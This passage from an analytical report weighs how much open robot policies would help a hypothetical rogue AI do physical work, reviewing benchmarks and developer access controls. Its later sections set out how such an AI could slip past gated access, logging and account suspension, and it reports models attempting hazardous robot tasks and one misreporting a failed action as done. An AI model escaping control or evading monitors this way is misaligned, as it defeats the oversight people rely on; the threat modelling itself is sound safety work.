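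The better closed policies are than open ones, the more capability a rogue AI gives up by relying on downloads.

Google, Figure, Generalist and Skild AI keep their leading policies private, and none has an entry under its own name on RoboLab-120. RoboDojo will test a private policy, but a team must publish the policy and its code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. So no common test includes these companies' best work. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* criticizes the continued lack of a robotics equivalent to Chatbot Arena, where public votes rank language models. Physical Intelligence is a partial exception because it publishes some of its policies, but the scores for π0.5 don't show what the company can do with the parts it held back.

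FLUX 3 Action allows one direct comparison, in which the open policy performs as well or slightly better. But Black Forest Labs came to robotics from image and video generation, so its policy may not represent what specialised robot companies have.

Other evidence comes from company announcements. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026), an article for The Robot Report, cites a Reuters report that Skild's model would run on Foxconn assembly lines in Houston that build server racks. Building racks is closer to maintaining a server room than any task on RoboLab-120, but the announcement doesn't include a success rate. Jayaraj also mentions GR00T N2, which NVIDIA previewed well before its planned release. NVIDIA said it succeeded at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading VLAs. So for a time, NVIDIA had a policy that may have been much better than the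 ones outsiders could download.

The delay can be short for companies that do publish. Runway took six weeks from announcement to release, and Xiaomi took about a month or less. For companies that don't publish, a rough guide is the 6 to 12 months by which open general-purpose models trail closed ones. A plausible range for robot policies is therefore zero to 12 months, though the upper end assumes that they lag by as much as general-purpose models do. The lag could be longer for skills that companies learn from robots already at work, because only those companies and their customers have the recordings.

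A lag in months is easier to use when converted into success rates. Physical Intelligence published its π0.5 paper in April 2025, and Runway released Praxis-1 nineteen months later. In that time, the top score in the table among policies known to be open rose from 28.0% to 46.2%, or about one percentage point a month. At that pace, a closed policy six months ahead would score about 52%, and one a year ahead about 58%. Progress may not be so steady, and a year's lead could matter much more on a task that no open policy can do yet, such as plugging in the charger.

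### From a download to a working robot

Even if a rogue AI has downloaded Praxis-1 and can send commands to a robot arm in a rented workshop, it may be far from getting any work done.

The policy first has to receive images like those it was trained on. *RoboLab* changed the lighting on two easy tasks, and π0.5 still succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. When the camera on the arm's wrist was moved, success fell to 60%. Slightly shifting the camera makes the gripper appear closer to an object or further from it than it really is. The AI can correct for this if it can calibrate the camera, or it can fine-tune the policy on images from the new position.

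The robot's controller also has to interpret the policy's output correctly. Some policies output joint angles, and others output changes in the gripper's position, so the same numbers can produce different movements on different machines. The controller then has to fill in the motion between commands. According to Jayaraj, an industrial controller typically corrects its motors about a thousand times a second. NVIDIA's smaller Cosmos policy runs at 15 commands a second on the robot's own computer, which leaves more than sixty steps between commands. If the controller smooths the motion too much, the gripper may arrive late and push an object away instead of grasping it.

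Most new robots need demonstrations too. Chen and colleagues' 100 demonstrations per task came to about an hour of recorded movement, and someone had to operate the robot throughout and put the objects back after each attempt. *pi05-block-transfer-lerobot*, a public record of one such adaptation, describes training π0.5 for 40,000 steps to make a two-armed robot with four cameras pick up a red cube and pass it to its other hand. An AI would have to pay someone to record demonstrations, find existing ones for the same robot, or make them itself by controlling the robot without a policy.

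The fine-tuning itself takes fairly little computing power. Physical Intelligence's software needs more than 8 gigabytes of memory to run a policy, 22.5 to fine-tune it with LoRA and 70 to fine-tune all the weights. For MolmoAct2, Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists about 12 gigabytes to run the model and 16 to 60 to fine-tune it, depending on how much of it the user trains. A single good workstation could handle the less demanding kinds of fine-tuning. For an AI on such a machine, collecting the demonstrations is likely to be harder than finding the computing power.

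Finally, a robot that works when tested may not work a month later. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, calls this site drift. Cameras shift, grippers wear, dirt builds up, and people change the fixtures that hold the parts. The policy may produce the same movements it did in testing even though the task has changed. A camera can show that the gripper dropped something but not necessarily why. Technicians start by comparing the robot's position and motor current in the failed attempt with those in the last good one. An AI with access to those records could do the same analysis, but it would still need a person or another robot to make physical repairs, such as tightening a camera mount.

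### Will robotics have a "Llama moment"?

Jayaraj argues that downloadable robot policies won't have the same effect as Meta's release of its Llama models, though many people in robotics expect them to. Outside teams could adapt Llama and use it straight away because they already had the computers and software to run it. Jayaraj thinks robot policies are different because every robot has its own controller, safety limits and surroundings. In his view, robotics will have its equivalent of the Llama release when a team can take someone else's policy, adapt it to its own robot, put it to work for a customer and still be able to tell what failed weeks later.

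The best evidence against part of this argument comes from the policy LAP-3B. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) suspected that VLAs transfer badly to new robots because they learn movements as arbitrary codes. They trained LAP-3B to describe movements in words that mean the same thing on any arm, such as "move forward 3 cm", and added a small component that turns the model's internal representations into motor commands.

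The researchers then tested LAP-3B, without fine-tuning, on three robots that were not in its training data. The tasks included putting objects in a container and pulling a tissue from a box. LAP-3B succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Every previously released VLA they tested scored zero, including a version of π0.5 that did well on the arm it was trained on. That version failed even on a robot with the same model of arm but a different gripper and wrist camera.

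Zha and colleagues also trained a copy of π0.5's design on LAP-3B's data, and it succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B. Some of the released policies' failures therefore seem to come from the choice of data and robot settings, and much of the rest from not using LAP-3B's new way of representing movements.

LAP-3B weakens Jayaraj's argument about the first day on a new robot. A rogue AI might now download a policy, connect it to an unfamiliar arm and complete a simple task without demonstrations. LAP-3B still needed demonstrations for harder tasks, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack. With 20 demonstrations, it got about halfway through these tasks on average. The researchers tested only single arms and left out tasks that need fast reactions or extreme precision.

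These tests don't address his argument about the following weeks. Zha and colleagues gave each robot 20 attempts at a task and didn't test anything like a month of wear and dirt. Companies also have stricter requirements than a rogue AI might. An AI that wants one box moved could use a robot that fails half the time, which a factory can't. But an AI that needed four weeks of server upkeep would need reliability much closer to what a factory needs, and it would have no service contract.

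### How open releases speed up robotics

Some progress in robotics happened because earlier work was open. That progress belongs under the progress effect in the four-world table, even though openness caused it.

One series of models starts with PaliGemma, a small model for understanding images and text that Google published in 2024. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 on it and released the result. Other researchers then built Spatial Forcing on π0.5 to handle three-dimensional space better. Spatial Forcing completed 8.0% of RoboDojo's simulated attempts, against 6.9% for π0.5, and lost somewhat less of its score when the surroundings changed.

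To build LAP-3B, Zha and colleagues started from PaliGemma's weights, borrowed π0.5's design, and trained on public recordings, including the Open X-Embodiment collection, which Google DeepMind organised with many other institutions. An earlier free policy, OpenVLA, was trained on 970,000 recordings from the same collection. Training LAP-3B took about ten hours on 64 of Google's chips. The researchers have published the weights, so other groups can build on them.

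LAP-3B did not use π0.5's weights. If Physical Intelligence had published only its paper, Zha and colleagues could still have copied the design. They couldn't easily have replaced the open general-purpose model or the open recordings, but this comparison holds open general-purpose models fixed. Of these two cases, only Spatial Forcing built directly on a published robot policy, and it gained about one percentage point.

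Open policies also make shared tests possible. Chen and colleagues brought 30 policies into one system and found weaknesses that developers can now work on. This benefit is real but very hard to measure.

Robotics progress doesn't always need open weights. Runway built Praxis-1 from its own video models. The robotics company mimic built FLUX-mimic by combining Black Forest Labs' video model with its own recordings and hardware, while the movement-predicting version was still available only to partners. If nobody published weights, more companies would probably make private deals like this one, and university groups would lose the most.

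An analyst can allow for all this by assuming a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that robot policies would be a year behind if nobody had ever published one. With progress of one percentage point a month, today's best policy would succeed in about 35% of attempts on RoboLab-120 instead of 46.2%. If developers also turned the AI away half the time, as in the earlier example, its chance of success would be about 17%. Open policies would then have added 29 percentage points, compared with 23 if robotics had advanced as fast without them.

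A developer deciding whether to release its next policy should count only the future progress that the release would cause. It should also consider what it publishes besides the weights, because LAP-3B's history suggests that a detailed paper and a public set of recordings can help other developers even when the weights stay private.

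## Measure what a general-purpose AI can do without a robot policy

General-purpose models have become much better at controlling robots since 2025. On some tests they now beat the robot policies that anyone can download, but are far slower.

### Connecting to a robot

In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, could not do the work alone. It got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

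Less than a year later, for a second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks from the first experiment. It took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. A rogue AI would need a helper to plug in the laptop, or a robot that it could reach over a network.

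Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back. Its program walked the robot round behind the ball but then pushed it with too little control. The teams' own programs had also failed, but people steering the robot by hand could nudge the ball home after some practice, because they could see it drift and correct for it straight away. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very probably write a working program with more time and better supporting software.

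Anthropic had made no concerted effort to teach Claude robotics, and it credits the improvement to general scaling. Robot companies could therefore have kept every policy private without slowing the improvement. It belongs under the progress effect because it raises the AI's chances whether or not robot policies are open.

### Controlling a robot by writing programs

A general-purpose model can control a robot by writing programs that call vision and motion tools, an approach known as code as policy. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of simulated tests for this approach.

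Suppose the model is told to lift a red cube and given a list of functions it can call. It writes a short Python program that sends the camera image to a vision model with the words "red cube" and gets back the pixels that show the cube. A depth camera measures how far away those pixels are, so the program can calculate where the cube is. The program chooses a point to grasp and passes it to an inverse kinematics solver, which works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there. The arm moves, and the gripper closes and lifts. If something goes wrong, the model can read the error messages and write another program.

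How well this works depends on how much of the job the functions do. Some earlier systems had a single function for stacking a set of objects in order, which left the model little to work out. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks, and success fell as they replaced such functions with more basic ones. Seven of the researchers used the same functions to write their own programs, which they debugged until the programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate when it had to write its program in one go with only basic functions.

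Letting the models see the result and try again helped a lot, and with this feedback, models using basic functions could do as well as models with ready-made ones. Written descriptions of what had changed in the scene improved the models' performance, but raw camera images made it worse. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now well behind the best, so the gap with human programmers has probably narrowed.

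Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, used separate agents for programming and decision-making. Claude models wrote the tools, with some human guidance. One tool approaches an object, grasps it, moves it and puts it down. Another model looked at the scene, chose a tool, and looked again after the tool finished. Four models each filled this role on five simulated RoboDojo tasks. Their average success rate was 18% when they chose each movement themselves and 53% when they used the tools.

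Looking again after using each tool seems important. Ge and colleagues also had two of the models write a complete program in advance with the same tools. These programs succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 56% when the same models made a new decision after using each tool.

Part of the gain came from one task, swapping two blocks, much of which the models could do by calling a ready-made procedure for placing a block on a pad. Success on that task rose from zero to between 80 and 100%. Without that task, the average still rises from 22.5% to 42.5%. Each model had only five attempts at each task, so all these figures are rough.

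The success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, rose from 8% to 48% when it used tools that Claude had written. This result matters most for a weaker rogue AI. The tools are ordinary code that anyone can copy, so if people post good ones online, an AI with modest abilities could get much of the benefit of a stronger model's programming. It could then have a usable substitute for a robot policy even if developers kept their own policies private.

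### Where the tools come from

The programs in *CaP-X* get most of their information about the scene from vision tools made by others. SAM 3, from Meta, outlines whatever object a phrase describes. Molmo 2, from Ai2, points to objects in an image. OpenCV processes images, Open3D processes three-dimensional data, and PyRoki solves the inverse kinematics. All five are free to download. Meta and Ai2 have published their models' weights, and the other three tools are open source.

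Grasping doesn't always require a trained model. Ge and colleagues' system gets points on the object's surface from a depth camera, and its tools contain the steps for closing the gripper on the object. An agent can also measure an object and work out for itself where the gripper's fingers should go.

SAM 3 and Molmo 2 are general vision models that remain available even if a robot company keeps its own policy private, so they belong in both columns of the four-world table, along with open general-purpose models. Counting every open vision model as part of the openness effect would give a much larger number, but that number would no longer isolate the effect of open robot policies.

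### One movement at a time

A general-purpose model can also write out the robot's movements itself, which is called direct control. At each turn, the model receives the instruction and the latest camera images, and replies with numbers such as the gripper's target position, its angle and how far to open it. The robot makes the movement, and then the next turn begins.

Until recently this hardly worked. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues reported that models controlling a simulated arm this way completed between 0 and 5.5% of their attempts at kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate.

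GPT-6 Astra is much better. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compiles its results on 12 benchmarks, seven from the paper's own runs and five from published records. Those records include *Astranomy*, a study by NVIDIA researchers that used RoboLab-120. Nobody had trained GPT-6 Astra on these tasks or given it demonstrations. Six of the benchmarks are below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attempts | Success |
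|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | Familiar simulated tasks in changed conditions | 64 | 98% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Simulated two-armed tasks | 47 | 91% |
| OpenViTac | Contact and insertion, using cameras only | 130 | 80% |
| Astranomy | Tabletop tasks from RoboLab-120 | 56 | 52% |
| RoboDojo | A wide range of simulated tasks | 2,100 | 22% |
| StationeryBench | Desk tasks with real two-armed robots | 100 | 7% |

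Berman and colleagues' kitchen tasks and LIBERO-MAX both come from an older benchmark called LIBERO. Differences in set-up may account for some of the jump from 5.5% to 98%, but the jump is too large for them to account for all of it.

The lowest score came from real robots, but it still beats that of the downloadable policy MolmoAct2, which scored zero on the same benchmark. Simple tasks on real robots go much better. Ge and colleagues cite an independent test in which GPT-6 Astra placed a block correctly with a real robot arm in 19 of 20 trials, taking two and a half minutes on average.

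### Does GPT-6 Astra beat the robot policies?

On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, the best of the policies tested in July completed 8.8% of attempts. Those policies had all trained on demonstrations, while GPT-6 Astra completed 22% without any demonstrations. Newer policies have caught up with GPT-6 Astra on at least some tasks. For five tasks they chose, Ge and colleagues list public leaderboard scores of 58.1% for the best specialised policy, 34.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.7% for π0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 60% using Ge and colleagues' tools, but under different rules and in only 25 attempts.

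Specialised policies lose most of this advantage when the scene changes. Ge and colleagues report that these policies typically keep 12 to 16% of their success when RoboDojo randomises where things are, whereas GPT-6 Astra keeps 87%. A factory can put every part in the same place each time, but a rogue AI working in a rented room, with whatever robot it could get, would face conditions closer to the randomised test.

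Du and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 on five groups of tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better in every group and completed every task that π0.5 completed. But π0.5 is a base model meant to be fine-tuned, and it was not fine-tuned for these tasks. The comparison is therefore fair for an AI's first day with an unfamiliar robot, but less fair once the AI has had a week to collect demonstrations for fine-tuning.

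### Good at recovering, bad at lining things up

To find out why GPT-6 Astra fails, Du and colleagues had it state the aim of each movement, then used it again to judge from the images whether the movement had achieved that aim. Because a model's judgments of its own work could be too favourable, people separately labelled 400 of the movements. The model's judgments of the outcome matched theirs 79% of the time, and it rarely passed a movement that they had judged a failure.

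GPT-6 Astra went for the wrong object in only 0.2% of its failed movements. It failed most often at grasping. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because the gripper was a little too high, too far to one side or holding only an edge. In nearly one in ten failed grasps, the model tried to lift or carry something it had already dropped.

The AI had corrected 57.7% of its failed movements by the end of the attempt, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. These figures mostly reflect RoboDojo, which supplied about four fifths of the failures. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations tends to do worse after a mistake, because the mistake puts it in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover.

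The model corrected 63.7% of its failed grasps but only 35.7% of its failures to line up two objects, such as a plug and its socket. More tries hardly helped after the first 30 movements. Fitting a drive, cable or memory module depends on alignment, so this weakness probably matters more for server maintenance than GPT-6 Astra's average score on any benchmark.

### The agents at the top of RoboLab-120

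Two systems that NVIDIA classes as agentic language models have the highest scores on RoboLab-120. AMP1 succeeded in 86.0% of its attempts and SenseNova-RoboRSI in 57.1%. On complex tasks they scored 79.1% and 50.6%, against 40.0% for Praxis-1. The leaderboard has a separate class for agents built on a vision-language-action model (VLA), so these two presumably don't use one.

NVIDIA doesn't name the model behind either system. SenseNova-RoboRSI's score is the same as the one *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests the system ran on that model. The match could be a coincidence, since Du and colleagues count 52% for GPT-6 Astra on the Astranomy episodes. *RoboRSI* (2026) may describe the same system. It includes an experiment on changing the underlying model, so the system's name isn't enough to identify the model that produced the score.

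The estimate depends heavily on which model AMP1 runs on. If it is a closed frontier model, the 86.0% result is evidence about AI A, the escaped frontier model, but only weak evidence about AI B, the open-weight model on one workstation. If it is an open model that fits on a workstation, AI B hardly needs a robot policy for tasks like these. Until the model is known, it is safer to use GPT-6 Astra's lower scores for AI A and to look for separate evidence on AI B.

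A rogue AI could also use more traditional software. An entry called Cosmic combines small AI models with task and motion planning, in which a program breaks a goal into steps and calculates a path for the arm. Cosmic uses about 350 million parameters and 10 gigabytes of memory, and it succeeded in 42.3% of attempts, a few points below Praxis-1.

### Harder tasks

Tabletop tests may overstate what general-purpose models can do. For *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI agents build RoboWorld, a set of more realistic simulations based on physical work in the American economy. In one task, a robot must weld a bracket to a plate well enough to meet an industry standard. In another, it must pour 150 millilitres of wine without dripping and put the bottle back.

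GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had three hours per task. None completed any of the 25 test tasks. Opus 5.5 did best, but it averaged only 0.06 out of 1 for partial progress and scored zero on 16 tasks. On 25 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 32%, GPT-6 Astra 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra 12%.

These results rule out any claim that frontier models can do physical work in general. They are weaker evidence about what an open policy would add. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models couldn't do, so a score near zero partly reflects their choice of tasks. They also checked only that each step was physically possible, sometimes with the help of invisible forces, so nobody has shown that a robot could finish every task. And they ran only general-purpose models on the full set, so a robot policy might have scored zero too.

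The models also misjudged their own work. GPT-6 Astra reported that the brake had stopped a forklift when the forklift had reversed into a wall. If an AI is looking after servers with nobody around, a failed repair could be worse when the AI believes it has finished the job.

### Simulations that wait for the model

RoboWorld pauses its simulation while the model thinks. Berman and colleagues also paused their simulations, to find out what the models could do if speed were not a problem. In the real world, objects keep falling, rolling and spilling while a model works out its next movement.

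Du and colleagues found that, across 74 tasks, GPT-6 Astra typically took 31.9 seconds to decide on a movement, while π0.5 took 0.11 seconds. Keeping a legged robot upright requires much faster decisions, about 83 a second according to Berman and colleagues. The models they tested could make only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without stopping to reason.

A general-purpose model can't make a robot walk by choosing each joint movement. It needs a separate program, or policy, to control the legs, and none of the models Berman and colleagues tested could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor without one. But walking policies are already widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so an AI that takes over such a robot can tell it to go forward or turn. Berman and colleagues also gave models a graphics chip and four hours to train their own policy. The better models did reasonably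 well at getting a four-legged robot to stand, but none succeeded with the humanoid.

Slowness matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, because a box or a server drive stays where it is while the model computes the next movement. If each job took half an hour, the five jobs a day in the server-room example would keep the robot busy for two and a half hours. The delay would rule out catching a slipping part and would make a factory very unproductive, but it wouldn't stop an AI from keeping a few racks running if its movements were accurate enough.

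### Using a slow model to train a fast policy

Aggarwal and Welleck found a way to control a robot with some of a frontier model's skill at the speed of a robot policy. In one task, a simulated two-armed robot had to take the lid off a gift box. In the other, it had to open the box and move a particular block into a tray. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each task. The programs succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting arrangements, but they could read the exact position of every object from the simulator, which no real robot could do.

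The researchers kept 1,000 successful runs as demonstrations and trained π0.5 on the camera images, joint readings and movements. Its success rate on the two tasks rose from 0% to 53%, and was just as high when they changed the objects' positions and appearance in ways that were not in the training data. Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the robot step by step, but it took about 29 minutes per task, compared with about two minutes for π0.5.

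For AI A, this is probably the best reason to download a robot policy. π0.5 needs so little memory that an AI could run a copy for each robot and save its own computing power for planning and unusual problems. That would matter mainly if it controlled many robots, such as a thousand arms. The method also doesn't require a person to record demonstrations, which otherwise looks like the hardest part of adapting a policy.

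However, the experiment took place entirely in simulation and was a narrow test, with only two tasks and one box. To use the method on a real server rack, the AI would need a simulation accurate enough that the policy would also work on the rack. It could try to build one, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for RoboWorld, but independent checks by other agents found serious physics errors in many early versions of those simulations.

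The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on π0.5's published weights. Aggarwal and Welleck didn't report training a new policy on the same 1,000 demonstrations without π0.5's earlier robot training. If such a policy did nearly as well, the open weights would have saved the AI little more than some training time, but if it failed, they would have supplied a skill that the demonstrations couldn't. This comparison would take few resources to run, and it would measure the openness effect for AI A more directly than any benchmark does.

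A policy can also help a model that isn't very good at moving an arm itself. In Berman and colleagues' tests, models did far better when they supervised a VLA than when they controlled the arm directly. The strongest models improved the VLA's results only on tasks it couldn't do alone. Even they made its results slightly worse on tasks it could already do, because they sometimes overruled good movements.

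### A robot arm run from one workstation

AI B can't use a frontier model, so GPT-6 Astra's scores are weak evidence of what it could do. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. In that study, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B ran on a single workstation and controlled a real arm with a gripper and a wrist camera. Air and colleagues' replication tests used Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, so an AI small enough to copy itself between ordinary servers may also be able to use a robot.

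The system had no robot policy and no trained vision tool. Qwen wrote its own programs to find objects by colour and depth, and a separate program limited the arm's speed, force and reach. The researchers gave Qwen six written guides, each 180 to 325 lines long, on jobs such as stacking one blue cup on another. They tested it on variations the guides didn't describe, such as cups of other colours and sizes.

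Qwen completed 30 of 45 trials without help. It succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with cups, three of five with rings on a rod, and seven of 15 with pegs that fitted their holes with about a millimetre to spare. The cup trials typically took four to 14 minutes. The peg trials often took half an hour or more, and the longest trial lasted 67.5 minutes. When Talwar and colleagues moved the objects and asked it to repeat a task it had completed, it took about half as long.

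Its failures would be more serious with no one in the room. In one trial it mistook a rectangular hole for a square one and pushed harder and harder until the arm's safety system stopped it. Safety stops like this happened seven times in the 45 trials, and an operator had to press the emergency stop once. An AI working alone might not be able to restart the arm or pick up a part that fell off the table.

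The guides were also a large part of the system. People had prepared them with help from Claude, and they included measurements and warnings about mistakes. Talwar and colleagues didn't test Qwen without them. A rogue AI would have to find similar guides or write its own by trial and error. But a guide is easy to copy once somebody has posted it, as are the tools that Claude wrote for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

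All 30 successes needed open general-purpose weights but no open robot weights, so they would still have happened if every robot company had kept its policies private. For slow, simple jobs like these, a downloadable policy may therefore help AI B much less than the poor scores of other small models suggest.

A robot policy could still speed up the work. The workstation's graphics chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, probably enough to hold both Qwen and π0.5, and Qwen's successful runs could serve as demonstrations for training π0.5. At about seven minutes each, 100 successful cup-stacking runs would take about 12 hours. But runs full of long pauses and corrections may be poor training examples, and nobody seems to have tried this with a model small enough for one workstation.

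## Find out what closed access would reveal or prevent

The four-world table is based on the guess that a developer with a gated policy would turn a rogue AI away half the time. To improve on that guess, an analyst has to find out what developers check and record, and whether those checks and records would expose a rogue AI that pays on time and asks for nothing alarming.

### Checks on the customer

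Suppose AI A, the escaped frontier model, wants to use a gated policy to control a robot arm in a rented workshop. It could open an account itself or pay somebody to open one. The policy's developer could verify the customer's identity, log images and commands, refuse requests, limit the number of requests or suspend the account.

An identity check would stop an AI that had no documents, and it would give investigators a name later. It would not stop an AI that hired someone with a real passport, who might believe the employer was an ordinary company. Where the checks are light, an AI may not need to hire anyone. Infobae's *Claude vulneró tres empresas reales* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 got an email address and opened an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The test instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation.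 A robot company could ask for much more than PyPI does, such as a video call or a visit to the workshop.

With closed access, the developer's logs of images and commands would show the room, the robot and the job. They would be very useful to an investigator who already suspected the customer, but they would do less to raise suspicion in the first place, because a server drive looks the same whoever owns it. Over several weeks, the developer might notice that nobody ever walked past the camera, but that is also true of some legitimate data centres.

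Models refuse only when a request looks dangerous, and even then rarely. In September 2026, the company Robocurve asked three models to do five hazardous things with real robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. According to Tom's Hardware, the models refused in 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came from Claude Fable 5.1, all on a task that involved stabbing a baby doll. On the other four tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. The robot policy MolmoAct2 never refused. Models that will put a screwdriver in a toaster are very unlikely to refuse to change a drive. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) also describes researchers bypassing the safeguards on commercial AI robots.

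Volume limits would matter most to an AI that wanted many robots. An arm that works for two and a half hours a day could belong to any small workshop, but a thousand arms on one account would stand out. Spreading them over many accounts would leave more records for the developer to connect.

When a developer suspends an AI's account, the AI immediately loses access to the hosted policy. It could still turn to another company, download an older policy or try to control the arm itself. It might also have kept recordings of successful runs, which it could use as demonstrations to train a different policy. A month of access could therefore still help the AI after the developer closed its account.

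### What companies offer in practice

Real arrangements differ greatly in who can get access and in what the company sees afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who can get it | What the company can see | Can it end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, on Google's servers | Anyone who signs up and accepts the terms | Requests and outputs, kept for 55 days | Yes |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | Testers whom Google selects | Possibly nothing, because the model runs offline | Unclear once the robot is offline |
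| A robot maker's closed policy on its own robots | Buyers whom the maker accepts | Depends on whether the robot reports back | Depends on the contract and the connection |
| Anthropic's hardware interface, in preview | Labs and manufacturers that Anthropic selects | Requests to Claude, but not to other companies' models | Only until the open-source release |

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the clearest case of gated access. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes a model in public preview that helps robots understand what they see, use tools and recognise when a task has succeeded. Customers need no particular hardware, and their software sends requests to Google's computers.

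Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains how it polices such requests. Automated systems scan them for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and staff may review a project that keeps looking suspicious. Google can then email the customer, limit or pause access, or, as a last resort, close the account. The policy does not mention an identity check, and an AI that asked which cable had come loose would not break any of these content rules.

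ER 2's terms also forbid safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport. A breach would give Google grounds to close the account, but the terms alone wouldn't make a rogue AI comply.

Losing ER 2 might not hinder a rogue AI much. The model outputs text, so it overlaps with the AI's own ability to see and plan, and even with ER 2 the AI would need some other way to produce movements. AI A could probably do without it, but AI B, the open-weight model on one workstation, would need it more.

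An analyst checking a company's logging should find out which logs the company means. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that customers keep for their own use and can switch off. Google keeps separate logs to detect abuse. In a 2024 notice to customers, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Google called abuse logging standard practice across the AI industry. Companies that host robot policies may therefore keep abuse logs too, but an analyst should confirm this for each company.

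In August 2026, Anthropic began a preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common interface through which AI agents can operate laboratory and factory equipment, including robot arms. The preview controls access to this interface rather than to a model. Each machine gets a driver, which is software with simple commands for reading a sensor or changing a setting. The driver also produces a file describing what the machine can do and which safety limits apply, so an agent can operate equipment it has never seen before. Connecting machines used to take weeks or months, and Anthropic says it takes hours or minutes with MHS. If the agent is too slow to direct every step, it can write a script for the machines to follow.

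Labs and manufacturers have to apply for the preview, so for now Anthropic can choose who takes part. But MHS works with any model, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's science partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that the company did not want scientists to be tied to one vendor. Anthropic is still working out its rules against physical misuse and how to enforce them. After the open-source release, a rogue AI that already had access to a machine with an MHS driver could operate it through MHS without sending Claude any requests that Anthropic might notice. The driver's safety limits would still apply unless they had been altered. MHS contains no robot policy, so any help it gives a rogue AI counts as part of the progress effect.

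### Closed weights that nobody is watching

A developer can keep its weights private and still not know what its policy is doing. In June 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) announced a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself, with no network connection. Running locally made it a little less skilled. After fine-tuning on fewer than 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in about 68% of attempts at seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, compared with 80% for Google's larger model and about 53% for the best earlier model that could run on a robot.

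Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device only to selected testers, and Google DeepMind's product page still listed it as a private preview in late 2025. Google therefore knows who received it, but gets no images from a robot that works offline. Parada says Google screens the meaning of instructions through its Live API, a separate online service, so this screening presumably stops when the robot disconnects. An AI that got control of a tester's computer could use the closed policy without anyone monitoring it.

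Robot makers can put closed policies on their own machines in the same way. Google has adapted On-Device to Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. What a maker learns after the sale depends on the contract and on whether the robot stays connected. If it does, the maker may also be able to control it remotely. Two robots with equally secret weights could differ completely in what their makers can learn and control, so the analyst needs the terms for the particular robot.

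Companies have good engineering reasons to run policies on the robot itself. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab on the safety of physical AI, point out that part of a robot's AI has to sit inside a fast control loop, which leaves little time for messages to a distant server. They also note that undoing an update, limiting use or shutting robots off is much harder when the robots are spread across warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would help, but it brings security and privacy problems. If companies move more of their policies onto robots for these reasons, they will lose some of their ability to monitor customers even if they publish no weights.

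A rogue AI's use of an open model can also be easier to detect than its use of a closed one. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can keep logs because every request passes through its computers. Google Cloud, for example, stores all prompts and responses for Claude Fable and GPT Astra, closed models made by other companies, for up to 30 days unless a customer has approval to opt out. A host could log requests to an open robot policy in the same way. An AI that rented Praxis-1 from such a host would be easier to spot than one using On-Device on a disconnected robot.

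However, the AI could leave the host and download Praxis-1 whenever it wanted privacy, which it couldn't do with a closed policy. Hosts don't log everything either. For its own ordinary models, Google Cloud records prompts only if an automated system flags something suspicious, and it exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default.

The gated column of the four-world table therefore covers two different situations. If the policy runs on the developer's servers, the developer has a chance to intervene every time the robot moves. If it runs on the robot, the developer's main chance to intervene may come before delivery. Open weights remove both chances, although they let outside researchers inspect the policy.

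### Why logs may not show what the robot did

A robot policy's log records the images the policy received and the movements it sent, but not necessarily what happened in the room. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, mention that software can report success after an object has slipped, because it infers the result from the robot's controller. For example, a log might show that a drive is in the rack when it is on the floor.

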